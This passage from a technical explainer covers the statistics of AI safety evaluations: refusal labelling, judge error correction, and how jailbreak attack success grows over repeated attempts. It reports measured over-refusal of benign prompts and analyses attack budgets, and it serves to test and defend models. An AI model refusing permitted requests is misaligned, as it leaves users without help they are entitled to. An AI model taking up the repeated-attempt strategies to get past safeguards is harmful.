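A finer outcome than pass or fail can provide more information from the same runs. In April, AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 are both failures in pass-fail data. But the steps within an attempt depend on each other, so ten attempts provide ten observations rather than 320.

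RefusalBench has a similar problem in its comparison of countries. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference in benign refusals between ten US models and six Asian ones (p = 0.39), and they state in the abstract that jurisdiction does not predict refusal in this sample. In the results section, they say more cautiously that the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Showing that two models are alike

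GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −36 to 36 percentage points, so the true rates could still be far apart.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that the evaluator would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least this large, and the evaluator tries to reject it in both directions. Two models count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each direction has its own one-sided test at 5%. To show only that an update isn't much worse than the current model, the evaluator can test just one direction, using a non-inferiority test.

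The evaluator must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, and a narrow margin requires many prompts. Suppose two models both fail 5% of the time. Showing with 80% power that their failure rates are within 2 percentage points of each other takes about 2,000 prompts per model if each model gets different prompts. If both models get the same prompts and disagree on 3% of them, it takes about 640.

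HiBayES treats two models as equal if one interval lies inside the other, without setting a margin. With normal intervals, this can only happen when the difference is not significant at the 5% level, so HiBayES counts some non-significant results as proof of equality, whatever the sample size.

The comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gives better evidence of equivalence. Their majority answers agreed on all 141 prompts, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on disagreement is 2.1% of new prompts, if the prompts count as independent draws. The versions are therefore equivalent within a margin of 3 points on this measure. Zhou and colleagues found a difference of 0.0 points between Gemini's Chinese and Spanish gaps, but the interval runs from −4.9 to 5.4 points, and they rightly decline to call the gaps equivalent.

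A margin also helps with the opposite problem, a significant difference that is too small to matter. With 100,000 prompts per model, failure rates of 5.0% and 4.8% differ significantly (p = 0.04). The table shows four invented results judged against a margin of 2 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the difference | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 points | Yes | The difference is large enough to matter |
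| 0.3 to 1.1 points | Yes | A difference exists but is too small to matter |
| −1.2 to 0.9 points | No | The models are equivalent for this purpose |
| −4 to 6 points | No | The data can't settle the question |

The right margin depends on how people use the model and how much harm a failure could cause. A difference of 2 percentage points in how often models refuse harmless questions may be negligible. For requests that could help someone build a weapon, even 0.2 points could matter, because that amounts to 20,000 more harmful answers per 10 million requests.

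## Errors in labelling refusals and harmful answers

The calculations so far assume that each 0 or 1 is correct. To produce these labels, someone must define a refusal or a harmful answer, and a judge must then apply the definition to thousands of texts. Mistakes at either step can change a rate by more than the width of its confidence interval.

### What counts as a refusal

The rule for counting refusals varies within the RefusalBench paper. Weidener and colleagues report that, of the 13,389 answers, 52.8% complied, 15.8% partly complied, 1.1% refused indirectly, 29.1% refused directly and 1.3% were non-responsive (empty, cut off or off-topic).

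| Labels counted as refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct and indirect refusals (results section) | 30.2% |
| Direct refusals and non-responses (methods section) | 30.4% |
| All three | 31.5% |
| All three, plus partial compliance | 47.3% |

Counting partial compliance adds 15.8 points. Whether to count it depends on what the study is measuring. In a study of over-refusal, partial answers belong with the refusals, because a biologist who gets half a protocol without the key step hasn't been helped much. In a study of misuse, half a protocol may already be harmful enough to count as compliance.

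The labels also depend on how the evaluator settles disagreements between judges. For 257 of the answers, the three judges each gave a different label. Weidener and colleagues settled these ties by choosing the most restrictive of the three labels. They say that these cases don't affect the refusal rate, because the final label in 256 of them was a refusal or a non-response. But only two of the five labels, compliance and partial compliance, are neither refusals nor non-responses, so any three different labels must include a refusal or a non-response. The rule would therefore have produced this result even if two of the three judges thought the model had helped. The cases make up only 2% of the answers, so the effect on the overall rate is small.

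### Phrase matching

The cheapest judge is a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this method with language-model judges. He sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, giving each prompt to each model once. Two judge models from other companies labelled every answer, and an answer counted as a refusal only if both labelled it as one.

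Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, while the judges gave 20.9%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers the question, so phrase matching overcounts its refusals. Opus 5 tends to word its refusals in a conversational style that isn't on the phrase list, so phrase matching undercounts them. No single correction factor could fix both errors.

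Phrase matching can also work well. Weidener and colleagues labelled answers to RefusalBench's control prompts with a program that searches the first 600 characters for refusal phrases. On a sample of 150 answers to the main prompts, the program agreed with the judges 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that it missed. This result may not hold for other models or prompts, and agreement could be much lower for a model that refuses in a different style.

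The judges in Jordan's study made mistakes too. Jordan labelled 100 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, choosing mostly cases where errors seemed likely. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and he disagreed with them on eight. In seven of the eight, the judges recorded a refusal or a partial answer where he saw compliance.

### Blocked by the provider or refused by the model

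Jordan separates three layers at which a request can fail. A classifier run by the provider can stop the request before or during generation, the model can write a refusal, or a filter can remove the finished answer. The provider's API usually reports which of these happened, through an error code or a stated reason for stopping.

The provider's classifier blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused 790 (11.5%) of the 6,870 that got through. GPT-5 mini had no blocks, so counting blocks as refusals would raise the refusal rate for Opus 5 but not for GPT-5 mini.

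| Method | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Judges, refusals written by the model | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| Judges, with provider blocks added | 20.9% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 mini refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by the first method, nearly twice as often by the second and equally often by the third. Someone choosing a service for daily work needs the result from the third method, because a blocked request is as useless to them as a refused one. Researchers studying how training affects refusals need the result from the second.

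Classifier blocks can account for most of the apparent refusals on a particular test set. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts for Opus 5 and the model refused 6.2%, so about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. RefusalBench instead records filtered answers as direct refusals. All the Anthropic refusals on its control set came from filtering, so those perfect scores measure the behaviour of Anthropic's service and are weak evidence of what the models would write without the filter.

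### Sensitivity and specificity

Two rates describe how accurately a judge labels answers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Both sensitivity and specificity are measured against careful human labels, which are themselves imperfect.

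Error rates vary widely between judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task had a sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flagged) of 0.974, while three general chat models had sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.65. Gao also reports precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The observed attack success rate equals the true rate times sensitivity divided by precision, so if the true rate were 40%, the classifier would give about 47% and the least sensitive judge about 3%.

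The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, publishes its judge's error rates. The judge, which combines several evaluators, passes 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flags 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. A system that never gave a hazardous answer would therefore score about 38% unsafe, and one that gave hazardous answers 10% of the time would score about 42%. The developers favoured a judge that misses few hazards, and they warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates.

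### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the analyst can work backwards from the judge's rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers. The judge flags most of the harmful answers and a few of the harmless ones, so the share it flags is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

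and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

If a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 flags 6% of answers as successful attacks, the corrected attack success rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. In 10,000 answers, about 345 would be truly harmful, and the judge would flag 310 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 9,655 harmless answers, or 290, so nearly half of the 600 apparent successes would be false alarms.

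The bias can go in either direction. Lee and colleagues show that it changes sign when the true rate is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), where false alarms and missed cases balance. For this judge, that rate is 23%. The judge reports too many successes when the true rate is below 23% and too few when it is above. A safety test with rare failures will therefore tend to make the model look worse than it is, while a test of a strong attack will tend to make the attack look weaker than it is.

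*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Precision in the example is 310/600, so the corrected rate would be 3.1% instead of 3.4%. The rate is lower because this method removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the 35 harmful answers that the judge missed. In one of the paper's comparisons, the correction moved an attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. That attack samples many answers and counts a success if the judge flags any of them.

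### When the observed rate is below the false-positive rate

If the same judge reports a success rate of 2%, the formula gives (0.02 − 0.03)/0.87, or −1.1%. The result is negative because the judge would, on average, flag about 3% of the answers even if none were harmful.

The usual fix is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review that used a language model to find similar comments, does this whenever the observed rate is below that model's false-positive rate of 3.2%. A corrected rate of zero means that the test can't distinguish harmful answers from the judge's mistakes, not that the tested model is safe.

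A negative corrected success rate can also mean that the judge's stated specificity is wrong for this test. With 1,000 independent harmless answers and a specificity of 0.97, the judge would flag 20 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Having people read the 20 flagged answers is better than reporting zero. If 15 of them are truly harmful, the success rate is at least 1.5%, even though the formula gives a negative estimate.

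### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. They come from a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Let m₁ be the number of harmful answers in that set, m₀ the number of harmless ones and n the number of answers in the test. With Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

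The first term is the ordinary binomial variance, and the other two come from the calibration set. The table applies this formula to the example with a reported rate of 6% and 100 harmful answers in the calibration set. It assumes that the answers are independent.

| Test answers | Harmless calibration answers | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Error rates treated as known | 0.9 points |
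| 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

With 100 harmless calibration answers, uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for over 80% of the variance. Labelling 900 more harmless answers halves the standard error, while running 100 times as many attacks barely reduces it.

Treating the error rates as known gives an interval from 1.8% to 5.1%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes the calibration uncertainty and makes small-sample adjustments similar to Wilson's, runs from 0% to 7.0%. This wider interval is the correct one, and because it includes 0%, the results are compatible with an attack that never works, although the narrower interval seems to rule that out.

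Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then deciding how many answers of each kind to add. When harmful answers are rare, the harmless ones matter most. However, a person has to read the answers to know which are harmless. Choosing answers that the judge did not flag would distort the estimates, because the sample would contain no false positives.

These formulas don't handle repeated answers to the same prompt. The peer-review study used a cluster bootstrap. Each round resampled papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and recalculated the corrected rate.

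### A false difference between models

A judge's errors would do little harm to comparisons if they affected every model equally. Suppose instead that two models both produce harmful output in 5% of 1,000 trials, and the judge has sensitivity 0.90 for both but specificity 0.97 for model A and 0.93 for model B. Specificity might be lower for model B because, for example, it refuses by explaining at length why the request is dangerous, and the judge sometimes labels these refusals as compliance.

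| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |
| Judge's rate | 7.4% | 11.2% | 3.8 points |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 5.0% | 9.4% | 4.4 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |

The judge's rates for the two models differ significantly if the trials are independent (p = 0.003), and a larger test would make this false difference more significant. Correcting both models' rates with one set of error rates enlarges the difference, because the correction divides it by 0.87.

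Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that two automated judges often labelled a characteristic safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error the judges rarely made on other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. A jailbreak that adds a string of gibberish may produce more confused answers, which some judges wrongly label as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows algebraically that the weaker of two attacks can then get the higher reported success rate.

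*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators reuse one calibration set for several models. A mismatch between the models causes an error proportional to 1/J, where Youden's J is the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a weaker judge makes the error larger.

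In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. One comparison of the two models with a shared calibration set gave a negative difference in accuracy with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak judge and a large enough mismatch between models, the shared correction did worse than no correction. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates match, particularly when the calibration set is small.

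These tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. If anything, refusals seem more likely to cause labelling errors, because companies train their models to refuse in different styles.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random subset of the answers from the test itself, and the analyst uses the judge's errors on that subset to correct its rate on the whole test:

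estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the subset

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers as harmful. In a random subset of 300, it flags 21 (7%), while people find 12 harmful answers (4%). The estimated share of harmful answers is then 6% + (4% − 7%) = 3%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets. In the form Fiedler gives,

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the subset)

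Setting λ = 0 gives the human rate alone, and λ = 1 gives the basic version of the method. The software chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives about 4% + 0.5 × (6% − 7%) = 3.5%.

The choice of λ can determine whether the judge is useful. The next table assumes a true rate of 3.4%, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 as before, 300 randomly chosen answers labelled by humans, and 10,000 other answers labelled only by the judge.

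| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.05 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.20 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.06 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.5) | 0.79 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. With the best λ, prediction-powered inference is as precise as using about 530 human labels alone. The gain is useful but modest because, with so few harmful answers, the judge's false alarms add a lot of noise.

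Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the judge has the same error rates on every model, but each model in a comparison generally needs its own human labels. The labelled answers must also resemble the rest of the test. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate could be biased if the labelled answers came from an older test with a different share of harmful answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction would remain valid in that case, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. For comparing models, though, a constant error rate is often the harder assumption to defend, so labelling a random sample of each model's answers seems safer.

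Evaluators normally have to choose the subset without looking at the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer versions let earlier results influence which answers are labelled next. An evaluator who sends only suspicious answers to human readers needs one of these versions, or at least weights that account for each answer's chance of selection.

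Both methods assume that human labels are correct. The MLCommons benchmark's documentation warns that trained annotators also struggle to label answers to jailbreak prompts, especially encoded text or harmful content inside a story. If annotators disagree about what counts as harmful, a correction can at best make the judge's labels match those of one group of people.

### Why more items don't help

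Other choices, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, also affect the result. Suppose the rates from reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the evaluator picks one wording. Every answer in the test then shares the same shift. The table assumes a true rate of 10% and one independent answer per item.

| Items | Standard error from items | Standard error with wording | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
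|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points | 23% |

The usual interval gets narrower as the test grows but stays centred on a rate that the wording has shifted. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls his general framework for this problem Total Evaluation Error. With N items, V wordings and R repeated labels for each combination, a simple version of his variance formula is

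items/N + wordings/V + (items × wordings)/(N × V) + residual/(N × V × R)

where each name stands for a variance. The second term doesn't contain N, so only more wordings can reduce it. Settings such as temperature raise a slightly different issue. Messing treats them as deliberate choices rather than random draws, and advises reporting how much the result changes under other values.

His safety experiment used 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. (RefusalBench also has 141 prompts, but this is a coincidence.) Three judge models each labelled every answer as safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

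Disagreement between judges about particular answers was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%, though one language model paraphrased all five versions, which probably varied less than versions by different researchers would. Intervals that ignored these sources covered the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

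Doubling the number of items in this experiment would have cut the variance by 38.7%, more than any other single change, because disagreements about particular answers partly average out over many answers. A judge's general leniency doesn't average out over more items. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance, but even averaging over several judges can't remove a bias that they all share.

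A judge can also be lenient towards one model and strict towards another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined this with 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt setup. Reliability in this study is the share of variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. With a single judge and unlimited items, it can't exceed

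systems / (systems + systems × judges)

where the first name stands for the variance between systems and the second for the variance in how judges favour particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60. With only the six current judge models, it rose to 0.80, so its height depends heavily on which judges an evaluator would consider using.

Anand's judges gave scores from 0 to 5, so these figures don't carry over to refusals. The formula still applies, because a judge that favours some systems is another case of error that differs between models. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

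Anand also found that the service relaying requests to the judges stored their answers and returned them when the same request came again, so 99.8% of the repeated scores were initially exact copies. An evaluator who missed this would conclude that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Putting the judge into the regression

The UK AI Security Institute extends the regression approach to judges. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, add the grader, human or automated, as a predictor alongside the model that wrote the answer. For pass-fail labels, a version of their regression is

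log-odds of a "harmful" label = intercept + model effect + grader effect + (grader × model) + item effect + (grader × item)

The grader effect measures general leniency, the grader-by-model term measures favouritism towards particular models, and the grader-by-item term measures disagreement about particular items. One Bayesian regression estimates all of these with intervals and also compares the models. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but do not measure how biased real judges are. Most of the examples use scores from 1 to 10, but the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for a wider audience, confirms that the approach also covers pass-fail outcomes.

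A judge can have a grader effect of zero and still be inaccurate. If it misses ten harmful answers and flags ten harmless ones, its overall rate of harmful labels matches the human rate exactly. The errors would appear only in the grader-by-item term.

The grader-by-model term can be large even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. The judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 labels 6% of answers "harmful" for a model whose true rate is 3.4%, so its odds of a "harmful" label are 1.8 times the human odds. For a model with a true rate of 50%, it labels 46.5% "harmful", and the ratio is 0.87. The regression would show a strong interaction, which would suggest that the judge favours the second model. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model shows whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

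## Attack success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so evaluators often allow several attempts at each prompt. "Attack success rate" can then mean any of three quantities. In this invented example, evaluators try each of two attack methods five times on each of four harmful prompts.

| Prompt | Method X, successes | Method Y, successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
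| 2 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The per-attempt rate is the average success rate of single attempts. For method X, it is 6/20, or 30%. The k-attempt rate, known as pass@k in research on code and mathematics, is the share of prompts that an attack breaks at least once in k attempts. For method X with k = 5, it is 50%. The best-of-several rate is the share of prompts that at least one of several methods breaks, here 75%.

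Some evaluators instead report the per-attempt success rate of whichever method did best overall. This figure tends to overstate the method's true rate because the best result is partly due to chance. If ten methods all have a true rate of 20% and evaluators try each one once on 100 prompts, the highest observed rate will be about 26% on average.

### Rates from different budgets

Extra attempts can raise the k-attempt rate but never lower it, and the same is true of extra methods and the best-of-several rate. Rates from different budgets therefore estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% using the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, while another scored 31% using one answer per prompt. If a prompt yields harmful output 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 −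 0.99^392, or 98%.

They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. At least one answer succeeded on 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same prompts and model reported 88% for its best jailbreak method, with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most others. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were arguably harmless, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new method tested with 50 attempts should have to outperform sampling 50 answers to the unmodified prompt.

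Attack budgets can still differ when every method uses the same prompts and judge. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many evaluations keep each method's original search settings, which leaves the budgets uncontrolled, and proposes giving every method the same number of calls to the target model. Evaluations also need to state what counts as one attempt, since some methods call the model many times before they submit a final prompt.

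### The same average with different k-attempt rates

Suppose two models each produce forbidden output in 1% of attempts. On the first model, each attempt with any prompt has a 1% chance of success. On the second, 1% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per prompt, the attacker has succeeded at least once with 63% of the prompts on the first model and 1% on the second.

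The general formula takes three steps. If an attempt on item i succeeds with probability pᵢ, it fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. The k-attempt rate is the average over the m items:

k-attempt rate = [Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k)] / m

| Success probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
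|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one prompt in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the k-attempt rate is highest when all prompts have the same success probability. Putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper limit, which can be far above the actual k-attempt rate.

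The same arithmetic applies to a legitimate user who retries after a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the time on RefusalBench's benign prompts, and its answers to a given prompt were nearly always the same. Based on the earlier estimate of its within-item variance, five tries would get a non-refusal on at most about 72% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 32.9% refusal rate, five tries would get one on 99.6% of them.

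Chouldechova and colleagues found the reverse case when they varied a model's sampling settings. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. At the more random settings, success became less likely on many prompts, but on others it went from practically no chance to a small one, and those small chances add up over 49 attempts.

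The ranking of attack methods can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared methods on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. One method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the method that started behind had succeeded on 93% of the prompts, compared with 75% for the other.

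### Estimating the k-attempt rate

Suppose n trials on one item give c successes, and n is at least k. The standard estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no success. Any particular set of k independent trials fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average over all the sets has that expected value too. The estimator is therefore unbiased.

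For example, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack described earlier. The estimated probability of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Inserting the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 66%.

The second figure comes from a biased method. Because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, underestimating p raises the predicted chance that all k attempts fail by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The method therefore understates the k-attempt rate on average. The bias can be large when successes are rare. With p = 1% and 100 trials, the true 100-attempt rate is 63%, but the insertion method gives 47% on average. About 37% of such prompts show no success in 100 trials, and for these the method estimates a success rate of zero for any number of attempts.

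The unbiased estimate for one item can be very noisy. With p = 1% and n = 100, its standard deviation is 1 percentage point for k = 1, 9 points for k = 10 and 48 points for k = 100. When k equals n, the estimate is either 0% or 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance for any k up to n. For a single item, a simpler method is to convert the ends of an interval for p into k-attempt rates. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from 11% to 60%, so the interval for the three-attempt rate runs from 29% to 94%.

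To estimate the generalised rate for a whole test, the analyst averages the item estimates and calculates the standard error from their spread, as with single attempts. Items that share a template are harder to handle. Qiu's design-effect correction worked for one attempt but left coverage too low for 16 attempts.

Qiu suggests two possible causes but can't separate them. First, the pilot data may estimate the intraclass correlation poorly when k is 16. The estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across random splits of the data, and a larger pilot raised coverage somewhat, to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with 10. Second, the simple design-effect formula may leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for 16 attempts. Qiu advises evaluators to flag such intervals as uncalibrated.

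### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

The unbiased estimator stops at k = n, but a real attacker may make thousands of attempts. The usual way to extrapolate is to assume that the items' success probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the observed success counts most probable (a beta-binomial fit) and then calculates

k-attempt rate = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

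where B is the Beta function, the constant that scales the distribution to a total probability of 1. For large k, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows, the unbroken share is roughly a constant times k^(−a). The forecast therefore depends mostly on a, which controls how many prompts have a success probability near zero.

| Distribution of success probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
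|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 58% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |

The assumption matters most for the prompts with the lowest success rates. Suppose one prompt succeeds on average once in 500 attempts and another once in 50,000. Both will usually show no success in 100 trials, so the counts hardly distinguish them. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86% for the first and 2% for the second. The estimate of how many prompts of each kind there are comes from the fitted curve, which depends largely on the results for prompts that succeeded more often.

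Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested such forecasts on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt. They fitted the distribution to small samples and compared the predictions with the full record. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the rates sometimes predicted success on more than 100% of prompts.

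Their method also makes more attempts on the prompts with the fewest successes, because a prompt that succeeds half the time provides little information about the success rate at large k. This helped in simulations, but they couldn't isolate its benefit in the real data.

Feng and colleagues studied only jailbreaks, testing 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. Their preferred version multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^a. If that share is 20% and a is 0.5, the forecast is 20% × 0.316, or about 6% still unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

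The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for inserting each prompt's estimated p. But nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by 6 points, so the method tended to understate the risk slightly. The proposed confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in a, assuming that the observed unbroken share is exact and the Beta distribution is correct.

Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the prompts. Based on 200 attempts, they predicted 466 in one case (the true number was 484), 382 in another (320) and 197 in a third (223).

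### How far the data can support a forecast

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that these forecasts need an assumption beyond the counts. If the evaluator knows only how many items had 0, 1, 2 and so on successes in n attempts, the data determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the population. But when k is greater than n, the k-attempt rate also depends on higher powers. Except in special cases, several populations will match the counts exactly but have different k-attempt rates, and testing more items doesn't help. The simplest example is the two models with a 1% average, which no number of prompts could tell apart with one answer per prompt.

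Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tests to measure the ambiguity. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Each range contains every share compatible with the counts from 16 attempts, even if those counts had no sampling error.

| Test and model | Range from 16 attempts | Value from the full record |
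|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.09% to 17% | 6.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 64 attempts, the range for the second row shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. More attempts per item can therefore narrow the range, which more items can't do.

The GSM8K data, from school mathematics, also show how a Beta distribution can fail. The model solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time and the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. A single Beta distribution fitted to the 64-attempt counts gave almost no probability to a problem that hard. It predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved, while the range that Singh and Singh consider plausible starts at 0.09%, more than 85 times as high.

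These results are compatible with the good forecasts from Feng and colleagues. Their forecast for GSM8K was that 99.999% of problems would be solved, and the true figure was about 99.8%. The error looks negligible when measured in percentage points, at only 0.2. That is acceptable for claiming that an attacker can break nearly everything, but not for predicting which prompts will resist attack.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces the single Beta distribution with a weighted mixture of several, which could give a few unusual prompts their own component. A mixture is more flexible, but its forecasts beyond n attempts still depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

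To get an interval without that assumption, Singh and Singh suggest starting with the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of items unbroken after n attempts. If its limits are L and U, the unbroken share after k attempts lies between L^(k/n) and U with at least the same coverage, if the items are independent draws from a population. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts are unbroken after 16 attempts. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 30% to 50%, so the interval for 32 attempts is 9% to 50%. For 1,000 attempts it is practically 0% to 50%, which is too wide to be of much use.

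### Rare failures in deployment

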